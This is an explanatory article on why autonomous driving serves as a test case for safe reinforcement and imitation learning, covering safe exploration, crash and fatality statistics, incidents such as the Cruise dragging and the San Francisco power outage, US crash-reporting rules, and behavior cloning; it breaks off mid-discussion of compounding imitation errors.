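# Autonomous driving as a test case for safe reinforcement and imitation learning

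## Why driving became a standard example for safe learning

An autonomous car is one in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Cameras, and in many designs radar and lidar (a laser range finder), sense the surroundings, and software turns their readings into steering, braking and acceleration. For more than two decades, engineers built that software mostly as a chain of separate, hand-tuned modules that detected objects, predicted where they would go and planned a path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how, by 2024 and 2025, developers were moving much of this work to neural networks that learn from recorded driving.

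A driving policy is the function that turns what the car senses into commands or a planned path. Engineers train one in two main ways. In imitation learning, they adjust the policy until it acts as human drivers did in recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts and receives a numerical reward based on what happens, and training makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. Researchers who work on safe learning keep returning to cars mostly because a policy trained either way will make mistakes, and on a public road a mistake can injure someone who never agreed to take part.

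### One street scene, two ways of learning

A car is travelling at 30 mph down a residential street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked delivery van 20 metres ahead. At that speed, the car covers 20 metres in about a second and a half, so software that issues ten commands a second can issue about fifteen before impact.

Reinforcement learning describes the scene with a few symbols. The state *s* at step *t* is everything that bears on what happens next: the position and speed of the car, the van and the pedestrian, the grip of the road. The sensors deliver only part of it, since a moment earlier the van hid the pedestrian, and the policy has to work from that part and from the readings just before. The action *a* is the command to steer, brake or accelerate. The policy, written π, gives each action a probability in each state. After every action the reward function returns a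 number *r*: perhaps a small positive one for progress, a small negative one for harsh braking and a large negative one for hitting somebody. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The E stands for the average over everything that is random, such as whether anyone is behind the van. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision 1.5 seconds away counts at 86% of its full weight, and one ten seconds away counts at 37%.

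Imitation learning needs no reward. In behavior cloning, its simplest form, engineers collect pairs of situations and human actions and train the network to predict the action from the situation. If the recorded drivers tended to slow down beside a van that blocked their view of the pavement, the network will tend to slow down too. Engineers don't have to write down the reason, and no one has to get hurt for the network to learn this. But few recordings show a pedestrian stepping out, and fewer show how to recover from a mistake that the human driver never made, so small errors can compound once the network is driving.

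Reinforcement learning can fill those gaps, but a learner that discovers by trial that collisions are bad must first collide. The algorithm estimates the value of braking by comparing what happened when the policy braked with what happened when it did not. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and the algorithm's estimates don't count a collision as bad until one has appeared in the data. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that the agent tries every available action early in training, and that "this curiosity may be fatal". Its example is a highway lane closed with concrete blocks. A standard algorithm may need a great many samples before it rates driving on in that lane as worse than moving over, and even after training has settled, errors in the network's estimates can produce an unsafe manoeuvre.

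Simulated driving lets researchers count a learner's crashes. *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares two learners on simulated driving with lane changes. One is unprotected, while a supervising program keeps the other from taking actions that lead to a collision. The unprotected learner crashed in 8.6% of its training runs, and the supervised learner never crashed. By about the 800th run, the two earned nearly the same reward. The simulator's crash rate would not carry over to a real car, but the pattern is instructive because the unprotected learner gained nothing from its crashes.

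*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a stricter version, in which the agent can choose only actions that were checked beforehand using a mathematical model of the intersection. The agent never receives the collision penalty, but it still learns. In one scenario it reached its goal in 17 steps on average, compared with 77 for random choice among the same permitted actions, and neither policy had a collision in 10,000 simulated runs. An agent can therefore learn without crashing if someone supplies the knowledge of what is dangerous in advance. It is much less clear where that knowledge should come from on a street with parked vans.

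### How rare the worst outcome is

Once a policy drives about as well as a person, the difficulty becomes that the data contains almost no fatal outcomes. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), down from 1.19 in 2024. At 30 mph, a car making ten decisions a second makes 1,200 per mile, so one death per 91 million miles is one death in roughly 109 billion decisions. A single car would have to drive day and night for almost 350 years to make that many.

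The figure is rough. A car makes half as many decisions per mile at 60 mph as at 30 mph, and the death rate covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Newer rates also give results near 100 billion. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) reports 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would give 121 billion, though this rate covers only one quarter. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a non-profit that keeps its own data series, reports a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year.

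Deaths are so rare per decision that even a huge penalty for them barely changes the average reward. If a designer sets the penalty at a million points and one death occurs every 109 billion decisions, the penalty averages about a hundred-thousandth of a point per decision. A bonus of one hundredth of a point for a smooth ride is a thousand times larger. This rarity is also why it takes so many miles to prove a car safe by driving it. An untrained policy crashes too often to be allowed on a street. Once a policy is good, it crashes so rarely that it can learn little about the worst cases from its own driving.

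### ALVINN, a simulated highway and a cleaning robot

Accounts of imitation learning often begin with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network that Pomerleau (1989) describes in *ALVINN* had not yet learned from a human driver, contrary to the legend. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the middle of the road. He decided against real photographs because he would have needed a great many, taken under varied conditions, and would have had to start again if the camera's orientation changed.

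The network was tiny by current standards. It had 1,217 inputs (a video image of 30 by 32 points, a range-finder image of 8 by 32 and one signal for the brightness of the road), 29 units in the middle, and 46 outputs, of which 45 represented steering directions from hard left to hard right and one represented brightness. On new artificial images, it came within two steps of the correct direction about 90% of the time. On the real van, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking. Another Carnegie Mellon group had driven the same course twice as fast using conventional image processing. The network was attractive because half an hour of training had produced a road follower comparable to one that had taken the university's vision groups many months to program.

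In that report, ALVINN learned from a simulator, and learning from a person was still a plan. Pomerleau had already identified the main flaw of demonstrations, warning that examples of accurate driving would not be enough because the network also had to see how to return to the road centre after a mistake. A year later, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that ALVINN could learn in under five minutes from a human driver's responses, and that it had driven at up to 20 mph on paved and unpaved roads.

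The next landmark, Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. Like Pomerleau's work, it was not primarily about safety. Drivers passing the parked van trade speed against the chance that somebody is behind it, but few could say how much weight they give each. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert driver maximises a reward of the form *w·φ(s)*, where φ is a list of known features of the situation (say, lane, speed and distance to the car in front) and *w* is an unknown list of weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of a whole policy is also a weighted sum, *w·μ(π)*, where μ(π) holds the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. If a learned policy produces nearly the same totals as the expert, it earns nearly the same reward, whatever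 the true weights are. The method can therefore guarantee performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own reward, without recovering the true weights. This guarantee holds only if the feature list covers what the expert's reward depends on. If the list omits "view of the pavement blocked", a policy can match the expert's totals and still pass the van less carefully than the expert would.

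Abbeel and Ng used a simulated highway as their test case, and others kept using it after their paper. Ge's lecture slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* use driving as the example task and list simulated highway driving among the problems the approach had solved. *Designed for Flexibility* (2017) presents a new highway simulator for the same line of research and tests it on Abbeel and Ng's setting and on settings from 2010 and 2016.

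Safety researchers now call the collision problem safe exploration. A learning system has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of those results may be too bad to accept. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made this one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The section on safe exploration also discusses robot helicopters, power grids and quadcopters. Autonomous vehicles appear in the introduction, as a field that had made rapid progress, but they are not central to the discussion.

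Amodei and colleagues discuss several remedies that suit driving very well. They suggest starting from demonstrations, limiting how far the learner may stray from them, and doing as much of the exploring as possible in simulation. They also consider confining the learner to states from which a trusted policy could recover, and asking a human before risky actions, though these may come too often or too fast for a human to judge. They concede that many projects get by with a hard-coded escape manoeuvre, but argue that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, conditions that a city street does not meet.

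Experimental work made driving the default example. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that unconstrained exploration keeps reinforcement learning out of safety-critical uses, and takes intersections as its test. *MetaDrive* (2021) turned the problem into a benchmark in which obstacles lie at random on a simulated road, each crash adds 1 to a running cost while the drive continues, and the learner has to balance reward against cost. The benchmark also includes about 36,000 recorded steps of human driving, and policies that learn only from these cause no crashes during training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (March 2026) calls autonomous driving "a typical safety-critical task" without further explanation. It counts collisions and road departures both during and after training, and deliberately keeps the simulated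 vehicle in unsafe situations while gathering data, which would be unthinkable on a real street.

Driving is a sensible example for safe learning because mistakes can kill people, including bystanders who had nothing to gain from the experiment, whereas a video game can be restarted after a bad move. People also demonstrate competent driving in enormous numbers every day, while demonstrations of running a power grid are probably much scarcer. Traffic is regular enough for simulators to be useful, if imperfect. Researchers can compare a system's safety with that of human drivers, using records such as the US federal data on fatal crashes, which go back to 1975. Driving is also easier in one respect than many other uses of machine learning, because everyone agrees that a collision is bad, and designers don't first have to settle what counts as harm.

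### Which parts of a deployed car are learned

Critics can fairly object that nobody trains a car the way the example describes, by letting it hit pedestrians until it learns not to. Companies rarely let a car explore freely on a public road. Judging how far the objection holds requires looking at what companies have published about their systems, and understanding those publications requires the industry's terms for whether a human or the system is in charge.

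SAE International defines levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise constantly and take over when necessary. At Level 4, the system drives without a supervising human within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. When the robotaxi company Waymo opened in Austin in 2025, it began with a bounded service area and widened it as data from local traffic came in, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the human and the system, not how well the system drives. Tesla stresses in *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, that its FSD (Supervised) software can handle complicated city streets but is still Level 2, because Tesla designed it for a driver who watches the road. Some companies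 call such systems "L2++", which is a trade term.

Waymo operates at Level 4 and uses reinforcement learning, but in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop in which the driving policy collects rewards and penalties inside a simulator. In an outer loop, a second learned model, the Critic, flags poor driving from real trips. Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in the simulator, and releases it only after a safety review. On the road, a learned model proposes a path and a separate validation layer checks it. This layer mixes learned and hand-written parts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it "AI-based", but it enforces hard limits taken from physics and traffic law. Waymo does not disclose in either post how often the layer overrules the learned model.

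Tesla has gone further towards a single network. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one neural network that turns camera images into controls. Tesla tells the European regulators that the core of the system imitates good human driving, and has since confirmed that training also includes a reinforcement learning stage. The notes for version 14.3, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, list added rewards for "better proactive safety" and training on hard examples from customers' cars. Tesla does not say there where the trial and error takes place. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual method as imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning on rare cases, some from the fleet and some synthetic, and Tesla probably does something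 similar.

The learned share of the software is still growing. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15, and according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), a model trained on the fleet's preferences now chooses the route at the start and end of a trip. A few features still look like ordinary programming. For example, if the driver twice cancels the car's slowdown at the same speed camera, the car stores the location and stops slowing there.

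NVIDIA, which supplies the Level 2 software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses a learned end-to-end system for the core driving and runs a separate, conventional safety system in parallel. Companies disagree about how much of this separation is necessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, since even the best models "still hallucinate". He was talking about competitors, so his remark should be given less weight.

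The objection therefore holds on this narrow point. None of these companies describes a policy that tries random actions among pedestrians. They describe using human recordings and simulated practice, two of the remedies Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. But the risk now arises elsewhere. A policy trained in a simulator learns how simulated pedestrians step out from behind simulated vans, and if real pedestrians behave differently, it first encounters the difference on a real street. Amodei and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

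Every release of driving software is also a kind of trial. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that version 15 went to what Tesla's head of AI software called "the first wave of customers". Those customers had agreed to supervise the software, but the people crossing in front of their cars had not agreed to take part. Waymo holds that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that neither simulation nor supervised driving brings out. If that is right, some of what a driving policy must learn can be learned only on public roads.

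## Listing the harms the system must prevent

Developers need to list harms before training starts, because a policy learns to avoid only what its reward penalises or what human drivers avoided in its training recordings. The list should include collisions, as well as harms cars have caused that a simulator would miss if it counted only collisions. In the best-known robotaxi accident, for example, the car kept injuring a woman after the collision.

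A workable list has six harms. A car can hit a person or another vehicle, worsen an injury after a first impact, endanger people without hitting them, hurt its own occupants, and block traffic or emergency vehicles. When a human has to supervise the car, harm can also result from the supervisor trusting it too much. These harms overlap, and the recorded cause often includes a person or a company as well as the software.

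The first harm is hitting a pedestrian. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators concluded that the probable cause was the inattention of the car's safety operator, who had been looking at her phone. Cars with nobody at the wheel have also hit pedestrians, including a child in Santa Monica in January 2026.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

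Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her.

The robotaxi stopped, then set off again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation. She survived with serious injuries. The car was pulling over, which is sensible after a minor bump because a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard, but terrible when a person is under the car.

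Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Because of these errors, the car carried on instead of making an emergency stop. The summary attributes none of them to a learned component, so the crash should not be cited as a failure of imitation or reinforcement learning.

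A policy trained by reward can learn to move the car after hitting someone, even if moving injures the person further. Suppose a designer subtracts 100 points for each new contact with a person and adds 1 point for clearing the traffic lane. After a collision, the car can't recover the 100 points. Staying put earns nothing and pulling over earns 1 point, so a well-trained policy pulls over. If the simulator instead ends every run at the first collision, the policy gets no training on what to do after an impact.

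The designer could add a penalty for every metre the car moves before it has accounted for the person it hit. This would help only if training also included mistakes like the one Exponent described. A simulator always has the pedestrian's true position, but the Cruise car had to estimate it from sensor readings and got it wrong. A policy trained with perfect information about the person under the car will learn to stay put, but it may drive off on a real street when its sensors no longer detect the person.

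On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, this was partly because the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that its car pulled forward after the first impact and dragged the pedestrian. Electrek (2024) reports Cruise's explanation that it had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video but "internet connectivity issues" let only part of it through. A bad connection does not explain why nobody told the regulators about the dragging. Although Cruise and GM had commissioned its investigation, Quinn Emanuel harshly criticized the company's dealings with regulators, which it said revealed "a fundamental misapprehension".

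The incomplete account is a safety matter because regulators use such accounts to decide whether a fleet may keep driving. Cruise's driverless permits stayed in force for 22 days after the crash. Once the facts were out, the chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Smart Cities Dive reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations.

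### A car door, an ambulance and a power cut

Some harms occur even when the car's driving looks faultless. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the San Francisco cyclist Jenifer Hanki alleged that a Waymo blocked a bike lane when it stopped and that a passenger then opened a door into her path. She also alleged that the car's system for warning exiting passengers failed to alert anyone to her approach. A plaintiff's claims carry less weight than an investigator's findings, but opened car doors are a familiar hazard to cyclists.

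Many simulators don't model doors opening or passengers getting out, and they end a trip when the car stops at its destination. A policy that stopped in the bike lane would get a perfect score, even though a passenger could then open a door into a cyclist's path. To detect this harm, the simulator needs passengers who open doors and cyclists who approach from behind, and the score has to cover where the car stops and what happens for some seconds afterwards. The passenger could also be hurt by stepping out into traffic.

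Driverless cars can also endanger people without hitting anything, as when robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. These failures endangered emergency crews and the people waiting for them. NHTSA did not trace the failures to particular components. It refused to treat emergency scenes as rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers who get in the way can face fines and even jail.

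In one of these incidents, a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin in March 2026 until a police officer drove the car out of the way (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). A delay of a few minutes can matter a great deal to someone with a gunshot wound, even though the robotaxi didn't hit anything.

The largest documented case of blocking occurred on December 20, 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Waymo's cars froze in the middle of rides. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. The stopped cars put passengers, other drivers and anyone who needed an ambulance that evening at risk.

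Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Occasionally, a car sends a request for confirmation before it proceeds. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the existing congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

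Suppose that 40 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo's account of the power cut gives neither the number of remote staff on duty that day nor the number of requests. But any system in which cars wait for a person has a request rate above which the queue keeps growing. Testing one car at a time will not reveal this problem, because it arises only when many cars are cautious at once.

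The backlog may not fully explain what happened. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and stresses the danger when cars lose all contact with their remote staff. Waymo's account does not discuss lost connections. Testing for a backlog requires simulating slow replies from remote staff, while testing for lost connections requires simulating no replies. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first, which a policy that treats every car as independent cannot plan.

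Waymo paused its service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. Outsiders can't easily judge this trade-off, because companies disclose little about how much their cars rely on remote staff. Senator Edward Markey (2026), who questioned the companies about it, called the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators" and asked NHTSA to investigate.

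### When the supervisor trusts the car too much

At Level 2, safety depends partly on a human supervisor, who can come to rely too much on a car that drives well most of the time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, documented two such cases from 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road. Investigators have also found over-reliance in several crashes of Teslas driving under human supervision.

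On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling through San Antonio at 74.7 mph with BlueCruise switched on. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but vehicle data showed that neither the Ford's driver nor BlueCruise braked or steered before the impact, which killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing both of their drivers.

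In both crashes the Ford's driver escaped with minor injuries. These are the documented cases of the fourth harm on the list, injuries to occupants. A developer shouldn't grade a crash by what happens inside its own car, because these two crashes would then count as mild even though they killed three people.

The NTSB's probable cause for the San Antonio crash, as quoted by Collision Repair Mag, was that the driver failed to respond because of distraction, "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". For the Philadelphia crash, the board named alcohol, probable phone use and speeding as well as over-reliance. It also thought that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems at the time likely could not have handled the circumstances of either crash, which would have left the driver as the last defence.

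Ford had fitted a camera to check that drivers were watching the road, but a brief glance ahead reset the timer for the distraction alert. Suppose the alert came after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second would have her eyes off the road 89% of the time and never hear a warning. At the San Antonio speed, the car would cover about 134 metres during each four-second look away. The system also failed to distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held up in front of it.

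The NTSB wants driver-monitoring systems to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and to recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking.

### How to grade severity

The list needs a severity scale because a scraped bumper and a death cannot count the same. American police officers usually grade injuries at the scene on the KABCO scale: K for killed, A for suspected serious injury, B for suspected minor injury, C for possible injury and O for no apparent injury. Doctors and crash researchers prefer the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for injuries that medicine cannot currently treat.

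Engineers have to grade hazards before any accident has happened. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars, combines a severity class, ranging from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones, with estimates of how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avert the harm. Harm is harder to avert in a driverless car because no one inside can grab the wheel. ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a failed sensor, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. ISO 21448 calls the cause a "functional insufficiency", and NHTSA used the same term about emergency scenes in its letter.

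Grading a mistake only by its outcome makes the grade depend partly on luck, because the same mistake might break a wing mirror one day and kill someone the next. Nobody is hurt in a simulator, so the developer has to estimate severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from who or what the car hit. A plain count of crashes leaves out speed, which matters because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. At 72.4 mph, the Ford in Philadelphia carried about 2.6 times as much energy as it would have at the 45 mph limit.

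### What the US reporting order captures

Much of what the public knows about crashes of automated cars comes from reports required by one federal rule. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, requires companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

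The order's reporting rules form a rough severity scale. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag opened, or a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", a term that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing. Companies report less severe crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

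The order's definition of a crash is usefully broad. It covers cases where the car touches nothing itself, as long as its steering, braking or other behaviour contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's impact. An opened door that hits a cyclist should also count, because that is a physical impact between a vehicle and a road user. But the order requires an impact of some kind, so companies don't have to report a robotaxi that stops in the road and delays an ambulance, or one that drives through a fire scene without hitting anything. NHTSA says it can still consider incidents without a crash when it looks for defects.

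The reporting rules would leave a gap even for a collision as serious as the Cruise crash. After a five-day report, companies must file an update if they learn something materially new about any of nine items. These include the car's movement before the crash but not after it, so information that a car had dragged someone would belong in the free-text narrative. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of that narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain, two facts that outside researchers would badly want.

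The totals are also a poor basis for comparing the safety of automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in 2026 to extend the order, estimate that companies will report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year and 3,704 of Level 2 systems. But under the order, companies must report many more kinds of minor crash for automated driving systems. NHTSA also expects the operators of those systems to monitor every crash, while the maker of a Level 2 car may never hear about one. According to the NTSB, Ford's data link did not transmit whether an air bag had opened, and the board concluded that NHTSA's data is "likely not comprehensive".

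The order also doesn't require reports of how many miles each system has driven, so its counts alone cannot give a crash rate. The NTSB had recommended that NHTSA collect that data. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) closed that recommendation as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and asked instead that new Level 2 cars automatically notify their makers of reportable crashes. NHTSA had meanwhile received 14 public comments on the order, several proposing changes, and decided to keep it unchanged.

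A crash report also doesn't prove that the driving system was at fault. The 30-second window includes crashes that happened after the driver had already taken over, as well as crashes in which someone else ran into a robotaxi. The window is deliberately wide because a narrower one would miss crashes in which the system disengaged just before impact.

### From harms to measurements

NHTSA plans to ask the public how it should assess automated driving systems. The Office of Management and Budget lists the rulemaking, which would lead to tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable" and to metrics that predict and track safety. For now, developers have to choose their own measures. The table suggests some for each harm and a way they could mislead.

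| Harm | What to measure in training or testing | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a person or vehicle | Contacts per million simulated miles, with the impact speed and who or what the car hit | Simulated pedestrians may be easier to avoid than real ones |
| Making an injury worse | Metres moved after a contact before the system has accounted for everyone nearby | The test is too easy if the simulated sensors still show the person clearly after the impact |
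| Danger without driving into anyone | Shortest time to collision; how hard others had to brake or swerve; entries into emergency scenes; stops that put a door in a cyclist's path | Road users who only repeat recorded movements never brake or swerve in response |
| Harm to occupants | Peak deceleration; estimated crash forces on each seat; passengers let out into moving traffic | A policy can score well on comfort by braking too gently for a pedestrian |
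| Blocking traffic or emergency vehicles | Minutes of delay to others, with many cars running at once and remote help slow or absent | Tests of a single car leave out the queue for remote help |
| A supervisor's misplaced trust | Total share of time spent looking away, and seconds from hazard to braking, in trials with ordinary drivers | Professional test drivers may watch more closely than customers; a phone held up in front can pass for the road |

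## Training on recorded human driving

Most learned driving policies are first trained to copy human drivers. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, reports that this method, called behavior cloning, was still dominant at the end of 2025. It is weak on safety because collisions, blocked ambulances and carelessly opened doors affect training only indirectly, through what the recorded drivers took care to avoid.

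### From recordings to a policy

NVIDIA's 2016 experimental car is a useful example because its engineers published almost every step of their work. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes a network that converted the image from one forward-facing camera into a steering command.

The engineers first recorded people driving in New Jersey and, on highways, in four other states, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. They asked the drivers to stay attentive but otherwise to drive as they usually did. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They paired each picture with the driver's steering at that moment, which they stored as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius. On a straight road the radius is infinite, so 1/*r* is zero.

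The network only had to follow a lane, so the engineers kept the parts of the recordings in which the driver stayed in one and removed lane changes and turns. They used ten frames a second, since a higher rate would have added near-duplicates, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not become biased towards driving straight. Filtering is already a safety decision, because a policy can't copy a manoeuvre that the engineers removed, and any bad driving they leave in becomes an example to follow.

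In training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. For behavior cloning the standard loss is

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded examples, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the human took in situation *i*. Using natural logarithms, an example contributes 0.11 to the average if the policy gives the human's action a probability of 90%, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%. NVIDIA used the average squared difference between the network's steering and the human's. Minimizing that is equivalent to minimizing the average above if the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around the network's output.

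The choice of loss function matters when good drivers handle the same situation differently. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide, empty road, and half of the recorded drivers pass it on the left and half on the right. Minimizing squared error produces a policy that averages the two paths and drives into the box. A policy that assigns separate probabilities to many possible positions can put half the probability on each side. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) is a policy of this kind. It takes a top-down view of the street and assigns a probability to each position the car might occupy next.

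Averaging the loss also hides rare events. Suppose one example in 100,000 shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and the policy gives the human's braking a probability of only 1%. This fault adds 0.000046 to the average loss. Raising the probability on ordinary examples from 90% to 90.1% lowers the loss by about 0.0011, or 24 times as much, so an algorithm that minimizes only the average may leave the fault uncorrected.

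Designers must also decide what the policy should output. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, compares direct control commands with planned paths. Commands are easy to record, but successive commands may not produce a smooth manoeuvre, and the network becomes specialised to one vehicle. A planned path extends further ahead but needs an extra controller to follow it. The survey found no clear difference in performance between the two.

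NVIDIA tested its network in simulation first. The simulator played back about 100 miles of recorded video from Monmouth County, New Jersey, and altered each picture to approximate what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put it back. The engineers charged six seconds for each one:

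autonomy = 1 − (interventions × 6 seconds) / (elapsed time)

Ten simulated interventions in ten minutes, at six seconds each, would therefore give 90%. On the road, the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns. It also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. This was a remarkable result for 72 hours of data. But if each real intervention also took six seconds, 98% would mean one every five minutes.

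This simulation was closed loop, because the network's steering changed the next picture. The engineers could instead have run an open-loop test, comparing the network's steering with the human's on recordings held back from training. Open-loop tests miss a weakness that appears only when the network's commands affect where the car goes.

### How a 20-centimetre drift grows

A policy trained on recorded human driving can turn a small steering error into a larger one. If a car is travelling at 30 mph along a street with parked vans and its heading is one degree off, it drifts 20 cm from the recorded driver's path in less than a second. The error is still harmless, and a human would correct it without noticing. The policy's steering is less reliable there because the recorded drivers mostly kept to the middle of the lane, so its training data contains few images taken from 20 cm to the side.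 If it steers the wrong way, the car ends up 40 cm off, where there is even less training data.

This is covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy's own actions lead it into. Ordinary image recognition doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly the errors can compound. Each step of a T-step trip gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the human meets, the policy picks a different action from the human's with an average probability of ε. The paper bounds how much higher the policy's total penalty for the trip can be than the human's.

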